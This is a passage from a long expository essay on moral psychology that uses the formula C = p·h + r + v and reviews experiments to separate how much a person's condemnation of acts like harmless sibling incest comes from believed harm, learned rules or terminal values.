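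People who approve of the act may report as much harm as people who condemn it. The measure may still be working, because those who approve may have the same p and a smaller h, or think that adults are entitled to hurt themselves. But if the two groups gave the same answers only because the question was too coarse, their answers should differ when they are asked for percentages.

Some checks need an extra question or an extra version of the story. The observer can ask about a detail that has nothing to do with harm, such as whether the siblings were in France. A reader who doubts that as well is probably rejecting the whole story, or clicking without reading. The observer can also give some readers a version in which the siblings quarrel bitterly and stop speaking. If these readers report the same probability of harm as readers of the original, the question is measuring a general attitude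 to incest rather than a belief about this couple.

Participants' written comments can show that their stated estimate of harm doesn't reflect what they believe. If Nora puts the chance of harm at zero and then writes that Julie will never be able to tell her husband, she has probably accepted the stipulation as a rule of the exercise without believing it. Researchers can check this quickly by asking her what would happen to real siblings who did the same. A large gap between her two answers suggests that she may be judging the real case while reporting her belief about the fictional one.

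The observer can also test the effect of question order by asking half the participants about harm before the moral question and half afterwards. If those who have already condemned the siblings report much more harm, the verdict has partly shaped the reported belief, and subtracting p·h from Nora's rating would attribute to harm some condemnation that had another source.

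## Testing whether the harm belief causes the condemnation

Suppose the observer takes every precaution and learns that Nora puts the chance of harm to Julie and Mark at 70% and rates their act 7 out of 10 for wrongness. Across many judges, higher estimates of harm go with harsher ratings. This pattern would appear if people condemn the act because they think it hurts someone, but also if they condemn it first and then expect it to end badly. Disgust could also raise both the estimates and the ratings without either affecting the other. Asking about harm weeks before asking for the verdict does not show which came first, because Nora probably made up her mind about incest long before anyone questioned her.

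To test whether the belief in harm causes the condemnation, a researcher has to change one and measure the other. He can randomly assign people to two groups, give one group information that lowers its belief in harm, and compare the groups' ratings of condemnation. Random assignment spreads squeamish and strict people about evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in ratings must come from the information. He can also run the experiment in reverse by giving people a reason to disapprove that is unrelated to harm, then asking how much harm they expect.

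| What is going on | Condemnation when belief in harm falls | Belief in harm when disapproval rises |
|---|---|---|
| People condemn what they think is harmful | Falls | Stays the same |
| People expect harm from what they condemn | Stays the same | Rises |
| Disgust causes both | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Belief and condemnation feed each other | Falls | Rises |

Each kind of experiment tests only one direction of causation. For example, even if a moral argument makes people expect more harm, their belief in harm may still affect their verdict.

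### Changing the belief and watching the verdict

*Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) examined informational assumptions, the factual beliefs that people bring to a case. Researchers often study these by asking people to judge an act again under a different supposition. For example, someone may approve of a father spanking his son because she thinks spanking teaches children to behave. An interviewer can ask what she would say if children learned nothing from it. If she would then condemn the father, her verdict depends on that fact under her principles. But she can reason correctly about this imaginary case even if her own approval comes from growing up in a home where parents spanked.

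A test is stronger when people can believe the information it gives them. Researchers have run many such tests on the death penalty, because US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in 1972 that people who knew the facts about it would reject it unless they favored retribution. Liang, Liu and Lu (2019), in *Variability of Death Penalty Attitude in China*, gave Chinese students essays about the death penalty. An essay about wrongful convictions significantly reduced support for the death penalty in general. Essays about deterrence and the international trend raised support when the researchers asked about specific crimes. Students who believed in retribution were more likely to favor the death penalty, and the essays changed their views less.

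This looks like the pattern that C = p·h + r + v predicts, since facts about consequences should matter less to someone with a terminal value. But the example is imperfect, because a believer in retribution also has good reason to object to executing the innocent. In Japan, however, similar essays mostly affected believers in retribution and other people equally, or affected neither group.

Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, found that varying the country to change people's assumptions had no significant effect on their moral judgments in two studies of American liberals and conservatives. In the first, participants answered a questionnaire about moral relevance while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the second, they read about an American, Iranian or fictional "Kasbaran" government that violated the rights of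 a minority. Rampy takes the results as support for the view that intuitions produce moral judgments and that factual assumptions only justify them afterwards.

That conclusion goes too far, because moving a story to Iran may not change any belief the verdict depends on. A reader who learns that a government is violating a minority's rights knows enough to condemn it in any country. A null result is evidence that the harm belief doesn't cause the condemnation only if the experimenter can show that the belief changed.

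In their third experiment, Stanley and colleagues gave each of 636 people either the story about the cousins or the one about Jennifer, both from their first experiment. Some participants then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, although it had not. The control group read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. Everyone then rated how wrong the act was, again on a seven-point scale.

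| Story | Control group | Group reminded of possible harms | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark, as cousins | 4.57 | 5.04 | 0.47 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.62 |

The reminders made judgments harsher. The researchers assigned them at random, so differences in character between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. But the effect is small and imprecisely estimated. The interval for the cousins runs from almost zero to nearly one point, and Jennifer's ratings were already so close to 7 that they had little room to rise.

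It is also unclear what the reminders changed. They may have raised people's estimates of the risk. Or they may have made people take the risk more seriously without changing those estimates, which in the formula is a change in h. Participants may instead have taken a list of dangers as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Stanley and colleagues did not ask this group how likely harm was, so the experiment shows that attention to harm can increase condemnation, but not that belief in harm did. It also does not show what produced the 4.57 in the control group.

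### Changing the verdict and watching the belief

Experiments on the death penalty have also tested the reverse, whether moral judgments change beliefs about consequences. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often resolve a conflict between principle and consequences by adjusting their beliefs about the consequences. For example, someone who thinks that execution is wrong in itself but saves lives has to choose between her principle and those lives, unless she comes to believe that execution doesn't save lives.

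In *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (Relihan-Johnson, 2018), participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty is either right or wrong in itself. Those who read the essay against it judged execution more immoral than those who read the essay in favor, and were less confident that it deters crime. *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure* (O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the essays also changed beliefs about how likely the state is to execute innocent people.

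In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call this process factualization, meaning that people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluations. But an essay can change more than a reader's moral views. A reader who finds one side persuasive on the morality of execution may come to trust that side in general, including on deterrence, without feeling any conflict she needs to resolve.

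If Liu and Ditto are right, the same process could mislead an observer about Nora. Suppose she objects to incest as such. Being told that it did Julie and Mark no harm creates this kind of conflict for her, and she can resolve it by doubting what she was told. Her terminal value would then have produced her belief in harm, while the observer would think that belief caused her condemnation. He would expect evidence to change her mind, but she would find reasons to reject each new piece of it.

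*No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) reports six studies of how much danger people see when a parent leaves a child alone. Harriman and Ashbach, writing for the researchers' university, describe one story in which a ten-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage, and another in which an eight-year-old reads for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. Within each story, only the reason for the mother's absence varied. Either a car had knocked her unconscious, or she had left to work, volunteer, relax or meet a lover.

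More than 1,300 people rated the child's danger from 1 to 10. They rated it lower when the mother's absence was accidental than when it was deliberate, and highest when she was meeting a lover. Even so, they thought all the situations were quite dangerous. Harriman and Ashbach report that the average rating was 6.99 and the most common was 10.

The reason for the mother's absence affected the danger ratings even more when people also judged her conduct. The researchers had expected people to rate danger more soberly if they could express their disapproval of her in a separate question. This is another reason to ask Nora about harm and wrongness at different times.

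In WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016), one of the researchers describes the case that prompted the work. The authorities had treated a low-paid single mother as a criminal for letting her daughter do something relatively safe. Her critics spoke of danger, but the researcher suspected they were angry with her for not being a full-time mother. A legislator who took the critics at their word would try to make children safer, which might not satisfy them.

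Bad conduct is also evidence about what a person is like, so such results could arise without disapproval distorting anyone's judgment. *Moral judgment as information processing* discusses an older study in which a driver has a car accident while hurrying home to hide either a gift or some cocaine. People judged the driver more responsible for causing the accident when he was hiding cocaine. Guglielmo points out that they could reasonably infer he was a more reckless person. A mother who leaves a baby in a car to meet a lover might likewise seem less careful in general, and so less likely to have checked that the car was safe.

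This explains the difference between the lover and the job better than the difference between planned and accidental absence. Barbara Sarnecka, one of the researchers, notes that a parent who plans to leave can first give the child a phone or go over the safety rules. Children left on purpose are therefore almost certainly safer than children left by accident, yet participants thought the opposite.

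O'Connor and colleagues chose a danger that depends less on anyone's character. In one of their stories, 52-year-old Joe gets stuck in an elevator for 25 minutes with five strangers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the version, he is on his way to restore an elderly neighbor's air conditioning in dangerous heat or to buy cocaine. The 841 American participants read stories like this and rated the risk of infection from the described exposure alone. They rated it only 0.11 standard deviations higher when the errand was bad than when it was good. Some may still have assumed that a man buying cocaine would be careless about wearing a mask.

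A rough calculation from their figures shows that disapproval can account for about half of the statistical association between moral judgments and risk ratings, if the errands affected risk ratings only by changing what people thought of Joe and the others. Changing the errand moved moral judgments by 1.16 standard deviations and risk ratings by 0.11, or about 0.09 for each standard deviation of disapproval. The association between the two ratings was 0.17. The rest could come from people condemning what they consider risky, or from cautious people giving high answers to both questions. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for incest.

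Pointing out the influence of disapproval may not remove it. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) found in three studies that people often think it legitimate to let moral considerations affect what one believes. Participants thought, for example, that a morally beneficial belief needs less evidence than a morally risky one. If Nora considers it morally risky to believe that incest can be harmless, she may demand very strong evidence for that belief and think she is right to do so.

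Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued in *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014) that people understand wrongdoing as one party hurting another, so when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, they imagine one without deliberate effort. In five studies, supposedly harmless wrongs automatically brought victims, harm and suffering to mind. This makes it unlikely that people talk of harm only as an excuse they think up when questioned.

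But it does not show whether people perceive the harm or the wrongness first. The studies compared different acts, and acts that seem more wrong may also suggest more harm for ordinary reasons. A quick reaction could be an inference from harm to wrongness or from wrongness to harm. Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) accuse Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch", in which harm sometimes includes damage to groups, institutions and even spiritual things. If Nora thinks that incest harms the institution of the family, a helper can't reassure her by showing that two particular siblings are happy.

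### Correcting for partial belief

The experiments give some reason to think that belief and condemnation influence each other. To find out how much of Nora's condemnation depends on harm, the observer has to give her information and measure how much it changes both her belief and her rating.

Suppose an assurance that nobody was hurt lowers her rating from 6 to 5. If it removed all the harm she believed in, harm had contributed 1 point. But few people accept such assurances in full, as Royzman and colleagues found. If the assurance removed only a quarter of the believed harm, for instance by lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6, the lost point is a quarter of harm's contribution and the whole contribution was 4. Writing 0 for the values before the assurance and 1 for those after it, the formula gives

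harm's contribution = p₀·h = (C₀ − C₁) / f, where f = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

and f is the share of the believed harm that the assurance removed.

| Share of believed harm removed (f) | p before and after | Harm's contribution to the original 6 | Left for a rule or terminal value (r + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 to 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Half | 0.8 to 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| A quarter | 0.8 to 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| A sixth | 0.8 to 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
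| A tenth | 0.8 to 0.72 | 10 | −4 |

A negative figure in the last column could mean that Nora would approve of the act if it were harmless, perhaps because she values adults' freedom to do as they like. It could also mean that the observer measured her belief badly.

Small values of f make the result unreliable, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. If the observer knows only that the assurance removed between 15% and 35% of the believed harm, harm's contribution could be from 2.9 to 6.7 points. If the assurance did not change her belief at all, f is 0 and the calculation is impossible. Rampy's studies may have had this problem. No one can apply the correction to Stanley and colleagues' 0.47 points either, because no one knows how much the reminders changed people's estimates of harm.

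The correction assumes linearity, so that each equal fall in p lowers the rating by the same amount, but people may not judge this way. Suppose an assurance halves p and the rating falls by 1 point. Under linearity, harm contributed 2 points to the rating before the assurance. If even a slight risk matters a lot to Nora, so that harm's contribution grows with the square root of p, halving p removes only 29% of that contribution, which must have been 3.4 points. If she mostly disregards unlikely harms, so that it grows with the square of p, halving p removes 75%, and the contribution was 1.3 points. The observer can test for linearity by giving different groups assurances of different strengths and checking whether their average ratings fall in a straight line as their average p falls.

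The assurance may change something besides p. A paragraph about how happy Julie and Mark are may make them more likable, and people may condemn them less for that reason alone. A control group could read an equally warm paragraph about the siblings that has no bearing on harm.

Group averages can also mislead when only some people believe the assurance. Suppose a hundred people start with the same p. Half believe the assurance completely and lower their ratings by 2 points, while the other half reject it and don't change their ratings. On average, p falls by half and the rating falls by 1 point, so the correction puts harm's contribution at 2 points. That estimate is right for the people who believed the assurance, but the experiment doesn't measure harm's contribution for the others. They may be the people who worry most about harm, or they may object to the act itself and have rejected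 the assurance because it conflicted with their objection.

Even a correct figure for harm's contribution can include belief that condemnation has produced. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* describes a "dyadic loop" in which perceived harm and condemnation reinforce each other. Suppose Nora's evidence alone would make her put the chance of harm at 0.3, and every point of condemnation adds another 0.05. Suppose also that h is 4, and that a rule or terminal value contributes 3 points. Then

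C = 4p + 3 and p = 0.3 + 0.05C.

Both equations hold when C is 5.25 and p is about 0.56. Harm contributes 4 × 0.56, or 2.25 points. If the observer refutes all of Nora's evidence for harm, her remaining condemnation still sustains some of her belief in it, so p falls to about 0.19 and her rating to 3.75. Refuting the evidence therefore lowers her rating by 1.5 points, less than the 2.25 that harm had contributed. The other 0.75 points came originally from the rule or the terminal value but reached her rating through her belief in harm. A helper who wants to know what Nora would think with better information needs the 3.75 rating.

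### Whether groups differ in their beliefs or their values

Two groups that disagree about an act may have different beliefs about harm, give harm different weights, or have different rules and terminal values. The formula can separate these sources of disagreement. Suppose one panel of judges gives an act an average rating of 6.4 and puts the chance of harm at 0.7, while a second panel's figures are 2.8 and 0.2. If experiments show that h is 6 for both panels, the difference of 0.5 in p explains 3 points of the 3.6-point gap, and rules or terminal values explain the remaining 0.6.

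If h also differs between the panels, how much of the gap the beliefs explain depends on whose beliefs the observer imagines changing. Suppose h is 6 for the first panel and 4 for the second. The first panel's rating would fall by 3 points if it adopted the second's beliefs, but the second panel's rating would rise by only 2 if it adopted the first's.

Long before these experiments, the psychologist Karl Duncker took up a more general form of this question in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939). He claimed that societies which seem to disagree about an act usually give it different meanings. For example, medieval Christians condemned lending at interest, which modern people mostly accept. But medieval borrowers were typically in need, so charging them interest took advantage of their distress, whereas a modern borrower may use the money to make a profit and share some of it with the lender. Duncker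 thought that people who see an act the same way will also value it the same way. The Brahmin objection to eating chicken after a father's death fits his account well, since outsiders who believed that the meal injured the father's soul would probably object too.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for an exception and reported one in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), after research among the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but the Hopi did not think that animals were insensitive to pain or that an afterlife made up for their suffering. He concluded that they probably agreed with other Americans about the facts and cared less about what happened to the birds. In the formula, both groups have a high p and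 the Hopi have a lower h.

A defender of Duncker can reply that Brandt may have missed a relevant belief, such as one about the place of animals in the world, and no list of questions could rule this out. But the reply also weakens Duncker's position, because if every remaining disagreement is evidence of an undiscovered difference in meaning, no observation could count against him. Brandt's case is good evidence of a difference in values, though not proof.

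In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2025) take a position close to Duncker's, arguing that American liberals and conservatives both condemn acts that seem to harm the vulnerable but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Their questions cover the environment, groups that society treats as outsiders, powerful people such as the police, and the divine. Liberals tended to see some of these as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more alike in vulnerability. Across eight studies, these assumptions helped explain disagreements about abortion, immigration, sacrilege, policing and other issues.

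Most of this could also happen in reverse. A conservative's outrage at an insult to God may lead her to say that the divine is vulnerable. Womick and colleagues report that changing people's assumptions about vulnerability changes their moral judgments, so assumptions do influence judgments at least some of the time. But an experiment that creates a small difference does not show where the existing difference between liberals and conservatives came from. All the participants lived in the United States, and most of the samples were not nationally representative.

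Vulnerability is also only partly a factual matter. In this theory, it means the capacity to be a victim of mistreatment by another person, and mistreatment is a moral idea. A Hopi adult might agree that a bird on a string feels pain but deny that the children are mistreating it. If she then rated the bird low on vulnerability, a researcher would record a difference in belief, whereas Brandt found a difference in concern. It would help to distinguish belief from concern if researchers asked separately how much pain the bird feels, how likely it is to die, and how much each of these matters.

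## Telling a learned rule from a terminal value

Suppose Nora has examined the evidence herself and now believes that Julie and Mark came to no harm and ran no real risk. Her rating of their act has dropped from 6 to 4 and stays there. In the formula C = p·h + r + v, p is now 0, so the remaining 4 points come from a learned rule (r), a terminal value (v) or both. More evidence that the siblings were unharmed won't show how much comes from each, so the observer has to find out how Nora came to object and what would make her stop. That requires some idea of how people acquire prohibitions.

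### Prohibitions learned from experience

Cushman (2013) explains many moral prohibitions with two kinds of learning that computer scientists distinguish. A model-based learner has a model of what leads to what, so it can work out the likely results of each option and choose the best. A model-free learner has no such model. It stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. Each time it acts, it corrects the stored value by a fraction a of the error:

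new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

In Cushman's example, the old value is 1.3, the reward is 2.0 and the new value is 1.5, so the learning rate a is about 0.29. The learner keeps only the new value and has no record of what made the action rewarding.

Psychologists can tell the two kinds of learning apart in rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter feeds it until it loses interest in food, then puts it back at the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, which makes sense if it has stored a value for pressing but not if it presses to eat. Under other conditions its behavior fits model-based learning better, so rats seem capable of both.

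Nora's objection may resemble the lever pressing. If the adults around her reacted with horror whenever incest came up, she could have stored a strongly negative value for it that doesn't depend on how the siblings fare. Cushman explains the reluctance to push a man off a bridge to save five people in the same way. Most pushes that people have given or seen ended in tears or punishment, so pushing carries a negative value even when it would save more lives.

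Cushman, Gray and colleagues looked for bodily signs of such values in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked volunteers to hammer a plastic pipe that stood in for an experimenter's shin, smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica gun in the experimenter's face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a baby doll against a table. The volunteers knew the props were fake. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured resistance to blood flow, which rises under stress as blood vessels narrow. Before each action, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a pretend attack, 34 in those about to watch one, and 29 in the harmless group.

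If the volunteers had only been imagining an injured man, watching should have been about as stressful as doing. The result is good evidence that people can be averse to an act they know is harmless. It is weaker evidence about condemnation, because performers and watchers reported similar moods afterwards and the three groups gave similar answers to moral dilemmas.

To connect aversion with moral judgment, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife or to see a football player break his leg. Aversion to acts like the stage stabbing predicted who would refuse to sacrifice one person for several, even when the surveys were two years apart, while aversion to outcomes like the broken leg predicted this weakly at best.

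Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, points out that this correlation could have another explanation. People who take a rule against harming others seriously may for that reason dislike acts that resemble breaking it. Ayars also thinks aversion alone is not enough for condemnation. If an armed robber threatens Sam in his favorite coffee shop, Sam may dread coffee shops from then on, but he won't think their customers are doing something wrong. Ayars argues that to condemn an act, Sam would probably also have to see it as breaking a moral rule. If that is right, Nora's r requires a prohibition that she knows about, perhaps backed by a feeling.

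Cushman himself warns against explaining the incest taboo mainly by model-free learning. Evidence suggests the aversion depends partly on an evolved mechanism for recognizing kin, which responds to growing up in the same household. Part of Nora's 4 points may therefore come from an aversion that nobody taught her and that she might or might not regard as one of her values.

### Rules inferred from examples

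Children usually learn that incest is wrong without committing it or seeing it punished. The philosopher Shaun Nichols holds that parents tell children most moral rules. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, partly agrees, but adds that experience probably teaches the exceptions. For example, parents say "don't lie", and children later notice that nobody gets punished for white lies.

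A learner who is told a rule still has to work out how broadly it applies. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that learners do this with the size principle: of all the rules that fit the examples, the narrowest is the most probable, and each further example makes it more probable relative to the others. Suppose a child hears many scoldings for breaking things and none for letting things get broken. A rule against only breaking things explains this better than a rule against both, because under the broader rule it would be a coincidence that every scolding was for breaking.

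Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle on 480 adults with an imaginary island. In one version, 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles live there, and 7 of the Glerks and 28 of the Hibbles wear ribbons. Participants saw four Glerks with ribbons and learned that each was breaking a rule. Perhaps the rule forbids ribbons to everyone, or perhaps only to Glerks. If it covers only Glerks, there are 7 possible violators, so the chance of picking any particular one as an example is 1/7. If it covers everyone, there are 35, and the chance is 1/35. Treating the four examples as independent, the evidence favors the narrow rule by

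(35/7)⁴ = 625 to 1.

If the Glerks are the majority, with 28 of the 35 ribbons, the same four examples favor the narrow rule by only (35/28)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. The table compares these odds with what people concluded.

| Group's share of the island | Odds in favor of the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule, starting from even odds | Stated rules that were narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 70% |
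| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 67% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 50% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than calculated. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean toward rules that cover everyone. Seven- and eight-year-olds also took the sizes of the groups into account, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to all the islanders.

The size principle can also explain how someone comes to condemn harmless incest without minding it. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases of incest are harmful, and Nora grew up hearing only about harmful ones. Four such examples favor a rule against harmful incest over a rule against all incest by (100/90)⁴, or about 1.5 to 1. Even 20 examples favor it by only about 8 to 1. A reasonable learner in Nora's position could easily settle on the blanket rule, especially if her parents stated it that way. She would then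 condemn Julie and Mark because she had never learned to exempt harmless cases.

Railton gives experience a larger role. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) describes his 2017 account, in which people learn to model a whole situation, including what kind of person would act in a certain way. He supported it with new trolley cases. In Wave, you can wave five workers off the track, but another worker will see you, step onto the track and die. In Beckon, you can beckon a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. Both gestures kill one person and save five, and neither involves force, but people endorsed waving and rejected beckoning. Most said they would trust a roommate less if the roommate had beckoned (79%) and just as much if the roommate had waved (68%).

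The two cases also differ in the role of the man's death, which is a side effect in Wave but the means of rescue in Beckon. McHugh, Francis and colleagues reported that a confound had probably influenced Railton's results. In their larger replication, people's judgments depended both on the use of personal force and on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. A learned rule against using people could therefore produce the contrast between Wave and Beckon without any model of character. People might learn the distinction between means and side effects through experience, however, so the replication doesn't refute Railton's broader account.

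If he is right, an observer should be slower to assume that they have accounted for all of Nora's beliefs once p is 0. She may accept that the siblings are fine and still think that people who would do this can't be trusted. That is a factual belief, and an observer who asked only about harm to Julie and Mark would miss it.

### Removing the outcome that justified the rule

The rat experiment suggests a first test for Nora. The observer guesses what her rule is for, say preventing inherited disease and family strain, and removes both harms from the scenario. He has to remove them for everybody, not just for Julie and Mark, because people who call norm-breaking inherently wrong often defend the norm by its general effects, as Royzman and colleagues found. So he asks her to consider a country where medicine has ended inherited disease and decades of records show that families with sibling couples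 do as well as any other.

If Nora believes all this and stops objecting, her objection depended on those outcomes, and a helper can treat the rule as a shortcut. If she still objects, the observer has learned less, because she may have a terminal value or a stored aversion that no longer serves any purpose, or he may have guessed the rule's purpose wrong.

Change over time could help separate these explanations. If Nora's 4 points are a stored value and a is 0.1, then every harmless experience removes a tenth of what is left. About 1.4 points would remain after ten experiences, and about 0.5 after twenty. We wouldn't expect a terminal value to shrink like this. But people who find incest repellent don't seek out harmless examples of it, so they rarely have the experiences that would weaken the aversion. Cushman cites evidence that people also learn from watching others and from what others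 tell them, although the brain's learning signals seem weaker when people watch than when they act.

Unlike the rat that keeps pressing, people sometimes choose according to the current values of outcomes. In research described in Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn*, participants chose between money for themselves and electric shocks for someone else. A model that tracked the two outcomes separately and used their current values fitted the choices better than one that stored a combined value from past results. However, a laboratory task that is new to people is a poor guide to a taboo they have known since childhood, because a long history of reinforcement should make a stored value hard to change.

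### Varying what people have learned

An observer can also ask whether people with different upbringings judge the act differently, though ideally the experiences would be assigned at random. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) gave 2,328 people in four experiments a series of realistic dilemmas, each with one option that followed a moral rule and another that cost–benefit reasoning favored. Participants saw the outcome of each choice before making the next, and over 13 choices they shifted toward whichever way of deciding had produced better results. An earlier version, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), reported that the change carried over to a general questionnaire about utilitarian views.

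Experience can also change how people interpret new rules. Most of the rules people know forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this is why people expect a new rule to have the same form. When they changed which rules participants saw first, participants interpreted the next rule as having a different scope.

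The evidence from natural differences in upbringing is less encouraging. Ayars argues that if people condemn pushing the man off the bridge because of their experience with pushing, then people with different experience should judge it differently. Boys fight more than girls and watch more violence, and poorer people see more violence than richer people. But about 90% of people condemn the push, whatever their culture or education, and a study of 8,778 people found only a slight difference between men and women. Defenders of the theory can answer that a little experience is enough and nearly everyone gets it. That may be true, but this answer makes the theory much harder to test.

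We might compare Nora with people from a community that never taught the rule. If they don't mind sibling incest, teaching probably matters. But Nora's objection could still be a terminal value, just as a child of musicians may love music for itself even though she wouldn't have in another family. Universal condemnation wouldn't show that the objection is terminal either, since every society might teach the same rule for the same practical reasons. Because of the evolved aversion, people who grew up with a brother or sister may also condemn incest more strongly than only children who were taught the same thing.

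### Seeing how far the objection extends

The observer can then ask Nora about cases that no one has discussed with her. A rule she learned from a few examples may cover only cases like those examples, while an objection to some feature of the act should extend to any case with that feature. The table lists three simple accounts of her objection and what each predicts.

| Couple | Rule against sex between biological siblings | Terminal objection to sex within a family household | Aversion triggered by growing up together |
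|---|---|---|---|
| Biological siblings raised together | Condemn | Condemn | Condemn |
| Biological siblings who met as adults | Condemn | Permit | Permit |
| Adopted siblings raised together | Permit | Condemn | Condemn |

If Nora condemns the adopted siblings and permits the pair who met as adults, she is not simply applying a rule about biology. But her answers don't distinguish a terminal value from an aversion, because the last two columns are identical. She could also be following a learned rule, since her parents may have taught her that people who live as brother and sister must not sleep together. Someone else might object to incest between blood relatives for its own sake, and would give the answers in the first column.

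This test is good at showing what Nora objects to, which a helper needs to know anyway, but much worse at showing why. Irregular answers would be better evidence of her reasons. If she objected in the cases of siblings and half-siblings but had no view about adopted siblings, and said she had never heard what people think about them, she would probably be reporting a learned rule.

### Trade-offs and counterexamples

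Many people say that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Psychologists call the values behind such statements protected or sacred values. One of Cushman's examples is a ban on buying and selling organs, which many people would keep even if a market saved lives. A protected value is not necessarily a terminal value, though it can look like one because the person claims not to care about the act's consequences.

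In a paper published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how serious people are when they claim that no benefit could justify a forbidden act. They asked people to think of counterexamples, cases in which the benefits would be large enough to justify the act. Many people then gave up the claim. They seem to have stated a general rule without thinking of its hardest cases.

This shows that a protected value is often less absolute than it sounds, but it may still be a value, because someone can care about a thing for its own sake and yet trade it for something more important. If Nora has a terminal objection worth 4 points and permitting the act would save a thousand lives, she should permit it. Refusing the trade doesn't prove that a value is terminal either, because parents often teach rules in absolute terms, and a person who has never questioned the rule will repeat it that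 way.

Asking Nora what she thinks has been lost once she has agreed to the trade is more informative. If she permits incest to save the thousand lives but says something bad still happened in the cabin, she is treating the act as bad in itself. If she says the rule doesn't apply to a case like that, she is treating the rule as a guide. Her feelings are less reliable evidence because she might feel uneasy in both cases, as the volunteers did while preparing to hit a plastic pipe.

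People easily set aside moral rules they have only just learned. *Moral decision making on the fly* reports two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules from corrections, then applied them to further cases without feedback. When a rule conflicted with getting the best overall result, they chose the best result. People should treat a rule this way if they value it only as a means, but few would feel much loyalty to any rule a researcher had taught them the same day.

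Counterexamples can also appeal to a person's other commitments. May describes how quickly American attitudes to gay people changed, across age groups and religious denominations. May thinks many people discovered that someone they loved was gay, and could not go on respecting that person's relationship while condemning others like it. For some of them, the condemnation might have passed every earlier test for a terminal value. An observer could say either that the new information exposed a rule they had never examined, or that love for that person outweighed and eventually replaced something they had really cared about.

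### Explaining where the rule came from

Finally, the observer can tell Nora what he knows about where her objection came from and ask whether she wants to keep it. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work of Nichols and colleagues, distinguishes learning a rule from understanding it. A student who has memorized the formula for the area of a parallelogram can apply it, but a student who sees that it works by turning the parallelogram into a rectangle can also tell where else the idea applies. Likewise, someone who asks what a moral rule is for can notice where the rule fails to serve that purpose and improve it.

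Suppose half of the people who object because of a learned rule would drop the objection on hearing that the rule's purpose had lapsed, compared with a tenth of those who object because of a terminal value. An observer who starts at even odds and sees Nora drop her objection should put the probability of a learned rule at 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If she keeps it, the probability falls only to 0.5/1.4, or 36%. Dropping the objection is more informative because people have several reasons to keep a rule. Nora might think it still does good in ways the observer hasn't considered, or she might want to honor the people who taught it to her.

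How the observer tells the story will affect Nora's answer. Hearing "your grandparents were afraid of deformed children" makes her more likely to drop the rule, and hearing "your family has kept this rule for two hundred years" makes her more likely to keep it. Every value has some origin, and parents who learn that evolution made them love their children don't usually love them less. Learning the origin of her objection gives Nora a reason to reconsider only if it shows that she would not have formed the objection with better information. The observer needs normative assumptions to decide whether a rule Nora no longer endorses should still count for something.

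### Opposition to genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is a useful case for these tests because many opponents say that consequences don't matter to them. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) reports a survey of 859 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. Of the 803 who answered consistently, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott et al. call this group absolutists and conclude that arguments about risks and benefits will not influence many of them. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), which used national samples with 1,599 people in total, 81.3% of American opponents, 87.4% of German ones and 93.1% of French ones said that consequences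 made no difference.

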